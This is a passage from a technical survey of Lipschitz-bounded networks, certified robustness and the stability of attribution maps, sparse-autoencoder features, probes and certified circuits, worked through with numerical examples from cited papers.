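which has a constant of at most 1 whenever the block does. To bound the whole model, they first calculate how large the activations can become at each layer, because the attention bound depends on that. They then carry the Lipschitz bound forward layer by layer. Distance here means the largest root-mean-square change at any token position.

The table shows how often their 145-million-parameter models predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

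| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline required four times the training data and a bound too large to be useful for certification. For a margin of 1, that bound would certify a radius of around 10^−264, far below the smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format, which is about 10^−45.

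Newhouse and colleagues think their bounds may be loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry was 160 in the model with the bound of 10^264, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests that the activations stay far below the worst case the calculation allows. Small activations can still change quickly, so this doesn't show how steep the model is. At a smaller scale, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached a lower validation loss on Shakespeare's text than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

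Text poses a further problem because words cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Brau and colleagues describe one solution, which measures distance in edits to the text and certifies how many edits can be made without changing the prediction.

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz control in transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. More recently, *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained language models with an optimiser designed around a Lipschitz constraint to help them learn "impossible" languages, artificial ones with rules unlike those of human languages. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies what bounded transformers can represent in principle.

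### Is the cost unavoidable?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit to noisy data requires a very large model. Take n training examples with d input dimensions, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, by an amount ε, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

L ≥ ε·√(nd/p)

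The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at almost every point. Such a function is very unlikely to match random labels. The chance that a given function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times that, so a fit is likely only if log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters of limited size behaves like a collection of functions with log N roughly equal to p, which gives the formula.

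For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, leaving out ε and the constants, a model with 60,000 parameters would need an L of about 28. Lowering L to 1 would require 47 million parameters. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which reduces the number of parameters needed. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this estimate highly speculative. The largest LipNeXt model is 5 to 50 times smaller.

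The law sets a minimum size, but a model can exceed it without being smooth. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites one type of model that remains non-robust however many parameters it has. The factor d also depends on the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, and Peter notes that the resulting bound for arbitrary bounded data is of order ε·√(n/p), without the d. Peter shows that the original rate still holds under several weaker conditions, including some kinds of dependence between training examples.

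Béthune and colleagues prove that a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can reproduce practically any decision boundary. This is compatible with the law, which applies only when a model's outputs come close to the labels' actual values. To classify correctly, a model only has to give the right class the highest score, by however little. A small model can therefore have a constant of 1 and still classify its training data correctly, but its margins may be tiny.

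On CIFAR-10, the law does not seem to explain the poor results. It concerns how smoothly a model can fit its training data, and Prach and Lampert found that bounded networks do this very well. One had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on new images. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy on test images, while extra computation alone helped much less.

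Prach and Lampert give an artificial example of how this can happen. Each input has many entries equal to 1 or −1 and a tiny final entry whose sign always matches the label. The large entries also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that a classifier can learn only by seeing nearly every combination of them. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny entry and is always right. A small perturbation can erase that entry, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule instead, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of entries.

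Something similar seems true of real photographs. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of the test images correctly. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can make little use of such faint signals. This supports the view that much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from predictive but brittle patterns. If so, a bounded network has to give up some accuracy until it has enough data to learn the more robust patterns.

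More data may not remove the gap entirely. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that overlap between classes limits robust accuracy, because no classifier can be right about two nearly identical inputs with different labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. The disagreement depends partly on the perturbation radius. People recognise photographs correctly despite small perturbations, so an accurate and robust classifier should exist at small radii. However, a large enough perturbation can turn any picture into another.

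An accurate robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to train. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law for adversarial training, which improves robustness without certifying it. The best CIFAR-10 model in the scaling-law study took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train and reached 74% accuracy under attack. Under this law, reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around 10^30 operations, roughly a billion times as many.

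### Errors in the certifier

A robustness certificate rests on a theorem, but a program computes it and can have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found serious errors in the published GloRo software. They trained an ordinary, non-robust network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. With ReLU, this leaves the network's outputs essentially unchanged, but the software miscalculated the Lipschitz constants of layers with very small weights and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Another bug made the software certify any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius.

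Power iteration, the usual way to calculate a spectral norm, can make a certified radius too large even when the code has no bugs. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch, and its estimate approaches the true norm from below. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and leaves another unchanged, an unlucky starting vector could give successive estimates of 1.04, 2.14 and 2.98. A program that stopped at 2.14 would report a radius 40% too large. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and wrote a certifier that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof that its code is correct.

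That proof assumes the network also calculates exactly, but real networks round their numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from the verified certifier too. For normally trained networks, they occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the standard radii found none. But someone who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors. Murray did this by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next layer. Accuracy on handwritten digits barely changed, at 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were demonstrably false. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the certificates were demonstrably false.

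A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead calculates a separate limit on the rounding error and requires the margin to cover that too. Most of the networks tested lose few certificates under this requirement. All of them were dense networks far smaller than LipNeXt. LipNeXt also trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds much more coarsely than the 32-bit format of Murray's networks.

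## What does a Lipschitz bound prove about an explanation?

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. It also limits explanations calculated from the values the network computes, such as a probe's reading, but not explanations calculated from the network's gradients. Some tools for reading the network can also produce explanations that jump when the network's values change only slightly.

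### A certificate for a probe

Suppose the layers up to an activation a have a Lipschitz constant of L, and a linear probe computes w·a + b. A perturbation of length e moves the activation by at most L·e and the probe's reading by at most ‖w‖·L·e. If the reading is M above the threshold, no perturbation shorter than

M / (‖w‖·L)

can change the probe's verdict. With ‖w‖ = 2 and a reading 0.6 above the threshold, the certified radius is 0.3 for L = 1 and 0.00003 for L = 10,000. The √2 in the classifier's certificate is missing here because the threshold stays fixed while the reading moves. Rescaling the probe makes no difference, since doubling w and b doubles both the margin and the largest possible change.

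The certificate covers only the layers before the activation, so it doesn't limit how much the later layers can amplify a small change in the activation. A certified probe for harmful requests would classify every input within the radius the same way, even if the model refused some of them and answered others. That classification could also be wrong for all of them.

For language models, the radius has to be compared with the distances between token vectors. If a token's vector is at least 0.5 away from every other token's, a radius of 0.3 covers no other text.

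### Thresholds in sparse autoencoders

An SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum z for each feature, just as a probe does. With ReLU, the feature's value varies continuously with z, and the probe's bound applies. But many current SAEs use functions that jump. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced SAEs with JumpReLU, which keeps z if it exceeds a threshold θ and otherwise outputs zero. With θ = 0.5, a z of 0.499 gives 0 and a z of 0.501 gives 0.501. No Lipschitz constant can bound this jump. TopK, another common choice, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If two features with perpendicular directions of length 1 are tied at 0.5 for the last of the k places, a tiny change can swap which one is kept and move the reconstructed activation by 0.5·√2, or about 0.71.

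Researchers accept the jumps because these SAEs perform better. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), one reason is that ReLU corresponds to a penalty on the total size of the readings, while JumpReLU and TopK correspond to a penalty on the number of active features. A penalty on size also shrinks the readings of features that should be active. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) considers JumpReLU and BatchTopK state of the art. BatchTopK picks the largest values across a batch of activations, so during training an activation's features can depend on the other activations in the batch. After training, a single JumpReLU threshold replaces this selection, which removes the dependence but keeps a jump.

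The jumps in JumpReLU complicate theory and training. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that JumpReLU violates the Lipschitz conditions of the paper's theory, although it works well in the experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes that training a JumpReLU SAE requires straight-through estimators, which supply a substitute gradient where the real one is useless.

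We can still certify whether a feature is on. For JumpReLU, the calculation is the same as for a probe, with θ as the threshold. For TopK, feature i stays ahead of feature j under any perturbation shorter than

(z_i − z_j) / (L·‖w_i − w_j‖)

The full list of active features is certified only up to the smallest such value over all pairs of a kept and a dropped feature. With tens of thousands of features, the last one kept and the first one dropped will often be nearly tied. With a gap of 0.002 between them, weight vectors √2 apart and L = 1, the radius is 0.0014. A list of the 20 strongest features has the same problem, even if the SAE uses ReLU and the model is very smooth. This fits the earlier finding that synonyms mostly displaced weaker features while the strongest stayed on.

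With a fixed threshold, features don't compete, because whether each one is active depends only on its own z. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training. Reconstruction got worse when more features were active than in training, but training with several values of k removed the difference.

### Bounded slope and bounded curvature

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function's output can change, but keeping the gradient map steady requires a bound on curvature. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet its gradient flips from −1 to +1 at zero, so x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 give the same output and opposite gradients. Conversely, 1000·x has a constant gradient, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so its output changes quickly.

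This matters for Lipschitz-bounded networks because many of them use sorting or absolute values instead of ReLU, and both have kinks. When a GroupSort unit sorts two numbers, one of its outputs is max(x₁, x₂), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The table compares four explanations of this function at two inputs 0.0014 apart, using zero to represent a missing input.

| Explanation | At (1, 0.999) | At (0.999, 1) |
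| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| SHAP | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |
| Drop in output when one input is removed | (0.001, 0) | (0, 0.001) |

Integrated Gradients also jumps, because the whole path from (0, 0) to each input lies on that input's side of the kink. The last two explanations use only outputs and barely change. The removal scores are stable but misleading, because they make both coordinates look unimportant when each can nearly replace the other.

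Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, tried to derive the stability of gradient maps from the smoothness of the network. Their first theorem states that if a network has a local Lipschitz constant of L, its gradient map is also Lipschitz, with a constant of order L. The function |x| is a counterexample. The proof only reaches

λ ≤ 2L / ‖x − x*‖

where λ is the map's constant and x* is the neighbour for which the map changes fastest relative to distance. For |x| at x = 0.001, that neighbour is just below zero, so the bound is about 2,000, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero. This leaves only the earlier limit of 2L on the difference between two gradients, which permits a complete reversal.

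The second theorem is sound and doesn't require the network to be smooth. If the network's output never exceeds F in size, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2F/σ². The bound holds because SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. For example, the gradient of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, but after blurring with σ = 0.1 it rises gradually, from −0.68 at x = −0.1 to 0.68 at x = 0.1.

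For a class probability, F is 1, so σ = 0.2 gives a constant of 50. A perturbation of length 0.01 can therefore move the map by at most 0.5, while the map can be up to about 2 long. For a perturbation of length 0.2, the limit is 10, which guarantees nothing because two maps of length 2 can't be more than 4 apart. The theorem applies to an average over all possible noise, but Wang and colleagues used 50 samples. In a ReLU network, a map averaged over 50 fixed samples still jumps, but in smaller steps.

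Their third theorem applies the earlier curvature estimate to twice-differentiable networks. Within a distance δ of the input, the gradient changes by at most about δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at that input. This is not a strict guarantee, because it uses the curvature only at the input.

ReLU networks are not twice differentiable, so Wang and colleagues instead penalised an approximate Hessian of the training loss. With two classes, its largest eigenvalue works out as

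p(1 − p)·‖g₁ − g₂‖²

where p is the probability of one class and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two scores. The kinks appear nowhere in this expression. The penalty mainly flattens slopes where the network is unsure, which can make the jumps smaller but does not bound the curvature.

It still helped in practice. Wang and colleagues attacked the maps of 500 CIFAR-10 images using four attack sizes and combined the changes in each map's direction into one score. Lower scores mean steadier maps.

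| Training | Training accuracy | Gradient map | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Penalty on changes in Integrated Gradients | 49.5% | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The most stable maps again came from a network that had lost much of its accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the gradient map's score on ImageNet photographs from 0.93 to 0.31.

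These scores probably understate the worst case. On ImageNet, attacks designed for the gradient map changed Integrated Gradients slightly more (0.80) than attacks designed for Integrated Gradients itself (0.76). The image samples differed, but attacks designed for a method should normally change it more than attacks designed for another, so the attacks on Integrated Gradients may have been weak.

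### How often nearby inputs get similar explanations

Enforcing or even calculating a strict bound is hard for most networks. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore work with probabilities. Draw two inputs x and x′ from the data and consider only pairs at most r apart. A network f is probabilistically Lipschitz if, with probability at least 1 − α,

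|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

The astuteness of an explanation method φ is the probability that

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ·‖x − x′‖

Khan and colleagues derive the second property from the first for methods that compare outputs. SHAP gives each feature a weighted average of differences between the output with the feature and the output without it. Both outputs change by at most L times the distance the input moves, so one feature's score changes by at most 2L times that distance. For d features, the Euclidean length of the change in all the scores is at most √d times the bound for one score, so λ = 2L√d. λ is the same for methods that remove one feature at a time. For RISE, which averages the output over random subsets of features that include the one in question, λ is L√d, but the proof requires the network's bound to hold with certainty.

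In the max example, the SHAP bound is 2.83 and the actual factor is 1. For a CIFAR-10 image and L = 1, the bound is about 111, which is a weak guarantee.

The outputs "without a feature" are a bigger problem because the network computes them on inputs that may never occur in the data. Suppose x₁ is always between 1 and 2 in the data. A network could output zero on all such inputs but 100·x₂ when x₁ is set to zero. Its output is constant on the data, but the score for removing x₁ is −100·x₂, which changes quickly with x₂. The network's bound must therefore also cover inputs with missing features. Khan and colleagues state such a condition for SHAP but say that methods that remove one feature need no further assumption. This example contradicts that claim. A bound enforced on the whole network, as in the Lipschitz-bounded designs, covers these inputs automatically.

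Astuteness describes typical pairs of inputs, so it doesn't limit how bad the worst pair can be. With α = 0.001, a thousand of every million nearby pairs may break the bound, and an attacker would look for those. Khan and colleagues also defined "nearby" loosely when they tested the theorems. They set r to the median distance between training inputs, so about half of all pairs qualified. Measured astuteness stayed above the predicted minimum in every comparison, often by a wide margin. In a separate experiment, limiting a four-layer network's Lipschitz constant during training made all three explanation methods more astute.

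A method that gives every input the same explanation has an astuteness of 1 for any λ, so high astuteness doesn't make an explanation informative. A smooth network doesn't guarantee high astuteness either. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME often sorts tabular values into bins before explaining them. Two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then get completely different explanations, however smooth the network is.

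Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, extended the approach to Integrated Gradients and LIME. For Integrated Gradients with n features they obtain

λ = 3L√n · (largest distance between inputs) / (smallest distance between inputs)

For the max function, with the two inputs in the table and the reference point (0, 0), the formula gives a bound of about 4,240, while the actual factor is 1,000. Both numbers grow without limit as the inputs get closer together. The formula therefore gives a bound for any finite dataset but doesn't guarantee stability under arbitrarily small perturbations. The LIME bound also divides by the smallest distance. Its proof limits the change in the simple model's prediction, not in the coefficients that make up the explanation.

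Simpson and colleagues propose a normalised version of astuteness for comparing methods without choosing a particular λ. They also cite a positive result that Integrated Gradients is Lipschitz if the network's gradient is Lipschitz. Curvature is therefore again the relevant quantity.

### The maps of 1-Lipschitz networks

A bounded slope doesn't guarantee a steady explanation map, but it may still produce better maps in practice. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a loss from optimal transport, which here means matching the points of two classes so that the average distance between matched points is as small as possible.

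They prove that for an ideal two-class network f, the gradient at almost every data point x has length 1 and points along the line to its matched point in the other class. If the classes are a minimum distance apart and the margin setting is small enough, the point

x − f(x)·∇f(x)

lies exactly on the decision boundary, and no boundary point is closer. With f(x) = 0.3, a step of 0.3 against the gradient reaches the boundary. The map then has a clear meaning, because it shows which pixels to change, and in which direction, to change the answer most efficiently.

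Even an ideal map of this kind can jump. The function 1 − |x| is positive between −1 and 1, where its value is the distance to the nearer boundary point. That point is 1 when x is just right of zero and −1 when x is just left of it, so the gradient reverses at zero, although it is correct on both sides.

The experiments compared the plain gradient maps of bounded and ordinary networks on steadiness and fidelity. Steadiness is the rank correlation between the maps of nearby inputs. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map assigns to a group of pixels and the drop in the score when random noise replaces those pixels.

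| Images | Steadiness: bounded | Ordinary | Fidelity: bounded | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.156 | −0.001 |
| Faces, moustache label (CelebA) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.244 | 0.052 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| ImageNet | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.240 | 0.004 |

The bounded networks did better throughout, but a correlation of 0.4 between the maps of nearby inputs is still low. These networks use GroupSort, so their gradients can jump.

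The fidelity scores are also hard to interpret. Serrurier and colleagues consider the plain and SmoothGrad maps of their networks equivalent, yet on ImageNet the two scored 0.240 and 0.001. Either the measure is unreliable or the maps differ in some important way.

On ImageNet, the bounded network was 67% accurate, or 70% with twice the parameters, compared with 75% for the ordinary one. Both are well above LipNeXt's 57%, but the ImageNet loss used a margin of only 0.05, so accuracy is a poor guide to how large the certified radii would be. Training took three to six times as long as for an ordinary network.

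Serrurier and colleagues also compared the maps with ClickMe, a dataset of human judgements about which parts of a photograph matter for recognising the object. The bounded networks' maps matched these judgements more closely than the maps of over 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match them. The bounded networks may rely on the same parts of the image as people do, or their maps may match because the gradient of a robust network tends to resemble the image itself.

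Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, show why such a resemblance arises. A linear classifier that answers according to the sign of z·x has the gradient z everywhere, and the distance from an image x to its decision boundary is

|x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖·|cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For x = (3, 4), the distance is 5 if z points the same way as x, 3 if z = (1, 0), and zero if z = (4, −3). The classifier can be robust at x only if its gradient looks like x. In their ImageNet networks, too, maps typically resembled the images more as robustness increased, though the link was looser for individual images than in the linear case.

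Etmann and colleagues warn against equating this resemblance with interpretability. In a handwritten digit, the black background consists of zeros, which add nothing to x·z. A map might correctly show that the absence of a stroke there was decisive, but this would not raise the measure of resemblance.

### Adversarial training and maps that people prefer

Adversarial training also reduces a network's sensitivity, but without a certificate. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) studies its effect on attribution maps. The paper's theory, which covers a single unit, again links the map's stability to curvature.

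The study compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs an early layer's activations. 65 graduate students rated plain gradient maps for CIFAR-10. They also judged FashionMNIST maps and scored their trust in the classification from 1 to 5.

| Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output-side instability | Faithfulness | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
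| Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under random noise. Output-side instability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, still rose. This ratio can rise even when the map becomes steadier, because adversarial training is designed to reduce the change in the scores. For example, if the change in the map halves from 0.4 to 0.2 while the change in the scores falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. Bhusal and colleagues instead take the rise to mean that maps can fluctuate while the scores hardly change.

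People preferred the maps of the adversarially trained networks. When comparing maps directly, 58% found the one from the network trained with both adversarial training and blurring easiest to understand, 27% chose adversarial training alone and 15% chose ordinary training. Faithfulness improved much less. Bhusal and colleagues measured it by removing the most important pixels and recording how much the network's performance dropped. For plain gradients, adversarial training raised this score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on FashionMNIST and left it at 0.13 on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. For Integrated Gradients, the score rose by 0.07 on two of the three datasets.

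A map's appearance is therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness. Participants rated their trust in the classification about 50% higher for the adversarially trained networks. They could not tell from the maps that these networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images in both datasets.

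## Can an explanation be certified without rebuilding the model?

A Lipschitz bound gives a strict guarantee with little computation, but only for a network trained to have a useful bound. Most models that people want to explain already exist and have no such bound. Two other kinds of certificate can work for some of these models. One makes random changes to the input and takes a vote among the results, and the other computes with a whole set of inputs or activations at once.

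### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value and gives the answer that f would give most often over all possible noise. Suppose f gives the top class with probability pA under noise and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

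(s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of being below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25·(1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have these probabilities. Moving the image by d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. With two classes, the worst f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to d, so that the cloud crosses it as fast as possible. The share of copies that still get the original answer is then

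Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖d‖/s)

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers this share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well.

Nothing in the proof depends on how f works, so f can be as steep as any ordinary network. Averaging over the noise makes g smooth. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s. Randomized smoothing therefore also gives a Lipschitz bound, but for a different function from the original network.

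Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on pA with 99.9% confidence. They set pB to 1 − pA. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky sample can make the reported radius too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit on pA is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8 times s. With 100 copies, the radius can be at most 1.5 times s.

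On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 57% accuracy on unaltered images. The largest LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-bounded network described earlier, reached 22% and 41%. However, certifying one photograph with smoothing took 110 seconds, whereas a Lipschitz certificate takes a single run of the network. Smoothing certificates are also less certain because, unlike Lipschitz certificates, they rely on sampling.

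The certificate applies only to g, so a tiny perturbation may still change the original f's answer. Also, g is accurate only if f classifies noisy images correctly, and an ordinary network has not been trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images for this reason. An existing model may therefore well need retraining before it can be smoothed, although it needs no special architecture.

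### Which pixels stay important

The same vote works for an explanation that consists of yes-or-no statements. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reduced an attribution map to whether each pixel is in the top K% of the map. They computed the map for 100 noisy copies of an image with s = 0.15. They certified a pixel as important or unimportant if they could show with 99.9% confidence that more than 75% of all possible noisy copies would agree about it, and otherwise left it undecided.

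The radius is s·Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.10. For a certified pixel, more than half of the noisy copies will still give the same result anywhere within that distance. This is a short distance, equivalent to changing about 650 of an image's 150,528 colour values by one step each.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet-18, almost no pixels of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients maps could be certified, which fits how easily attacks change these maps. RISE did much better, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules.

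Maps can also be computed at a network's last layers and enlarged to the size of the image. At those layers, the plain gradient and a variant called Guided Backpropagation had among the highest shares of certified pixels, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Anani and colleagues checked this by combining four photographs of different classes into one picture and explaining the network's answer for one of them. The pixels certified as important fell in the right photograph about as often as expected by chance.

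These two methods still did well when the researchers tested faithfulness by deleting the pixels marked as important. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a regular grid of pixels disrupts the prediction whether or not those pixels are relevant.

### Whether the listed features are enough

Multiplicative smoothing instead certifies that an explanation is stable. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a list of features, such as 16 of the 64 square patches in an image. The explanation is stable if adding more features doesn't change the prediction of a model given only the listed ones. Ordinary models can fail this test. A vision transformer given only the quarter of a photograph that SHAP had ranked highest predicted "goldfish" with 96% confidence, but adding one patch changed the prediction to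 "axolotl".

Their smoothed model hides patches at random, keeps each one visible with probability λ, and averages the class probabilities over many such masks. Suppose there are 64 masks and λ = 1/8, so that each patch is visible in exactly 8 of them. Revealing a new patch can affect the output for those 8 masks only. No class probability can change by more than 1, so the average changes by at most 8/64, or 1/8. The leading class may lose that much while the runner-up gains as much, so if the gap between them is G, the answer stays the same for up to

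G/(2λ)

additional patches. A gap of 0.8 with λ = 1/8 gives 3.2, so the certificate covers three patches.

A fixed scheme generates the masks, so the model can run on all 64 of them and the result is exact. The guarantee is therefore strict, unlike that of Cohen and colleagues. Gaussian noise would not work because adding it to a mask would partly reveal patches that should stay hidden.

The certificates are small. Since G is at most 1, a certificate at λ = 1/8 can cover at most four of the 64 patches, and one at any λ above 1/2 can't cover any. Lowering λ raises these limits, but the model then receives less of each image and loses accuracy. Xue and colleagues found that this loss was especially large for ResNet-50 and smaller for transformers. When they searched for counterexamples, explanations often remained stable with up to half of the features added, so the certificates probably greatly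 understate stability.

Some of the same researchers respond to this problem in a follow-up, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025). They criticise earlier certificates as conservative and too dependent on heavy smoothing, and propose a probabilistic guarantee called soft stability, which works with any model and any attribution method. They also find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability.

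None of these guarantees covers the attribution map itself. If the image changes slightly, SHAP may list different patches, and the old certificate does not apply to the new list.

### Circuits and the examples that define them

The circuit researchers find depends on the examples they use. To find a network's circuit for crocodiles, they collect crocodile pictures and look for the components that matter most on them. A slightly different collection may give a different circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to this collection. They delete each picture with probability 0.6, run an existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component belongs to the certified circuit if they can show with 99.9% confidence that more than 95% of such runs would include it. They leave out undecided components.

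The certificate covers the addition, removal or replacement of up to r pictures, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

Here p is the deletion probability and τ is the required share of runs. An edited picture can affect only the runs that keep it. A run deletes all r edited pictures with probability pʳ, so a component's share of the runs can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.6, one edit could lower a share of 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 31%, so the radius is one edit.

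The paper's theorem is slightly too strong in stating that a component's status cannot change within this radius. Suppose the algorithm includes a component whenever a run's data include at least one picture with visible teeth. With six such pictures in the dataset, 95.3% of runs include the component, so it is in the certified circuit. Removing one of the six lowers the share to 92.2%, and the component becomes undecided. The formula guarantees only that most runs will still include it.

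Anani and colleagues also report radii of up to 59 edits. For a radius of 59, the formula requires deleting at least 98.8% of the examples in each run, whatever the value of τ, so radii this large are realistic only for large collections.

To test the circuits, the researchers switched off everything else in the network. In ResNet-101, certified circuits classified 95% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the whole network. They also used about a third of the components, while ordinary circuits used 70%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would have scored 100%. On unusually hard photographs, the whole network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. Much of that gain probably comes from removing components that support other classes. The results for GPT-2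 Small are easier to interpret. On the Mary and John task, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58% fewer connections.

Certified Circuits does not guarantee how a circuit behaves when an input changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) provides such a guarantee, using algorithms that prove a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. It also provides a guarantee for patching that holds while the patched values vary over a continuous range. According to Anani and colleagues, its reliance on exact verifiers restricts it to small models and to datasets such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

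### Computing with sets of activations

Verification replaces a single activation with a set containing every activation the allowed inputs can produce, then calculates how each layer transforms that set. If the explanation holds for the whole final set, it holds for every allowed input. Brau and colleagues note that deciding such questions exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so practical verifiers use sets somewhat larger than the exact ones. Any explanation they certify is therefore true, though they may fail to certify some true explanations.

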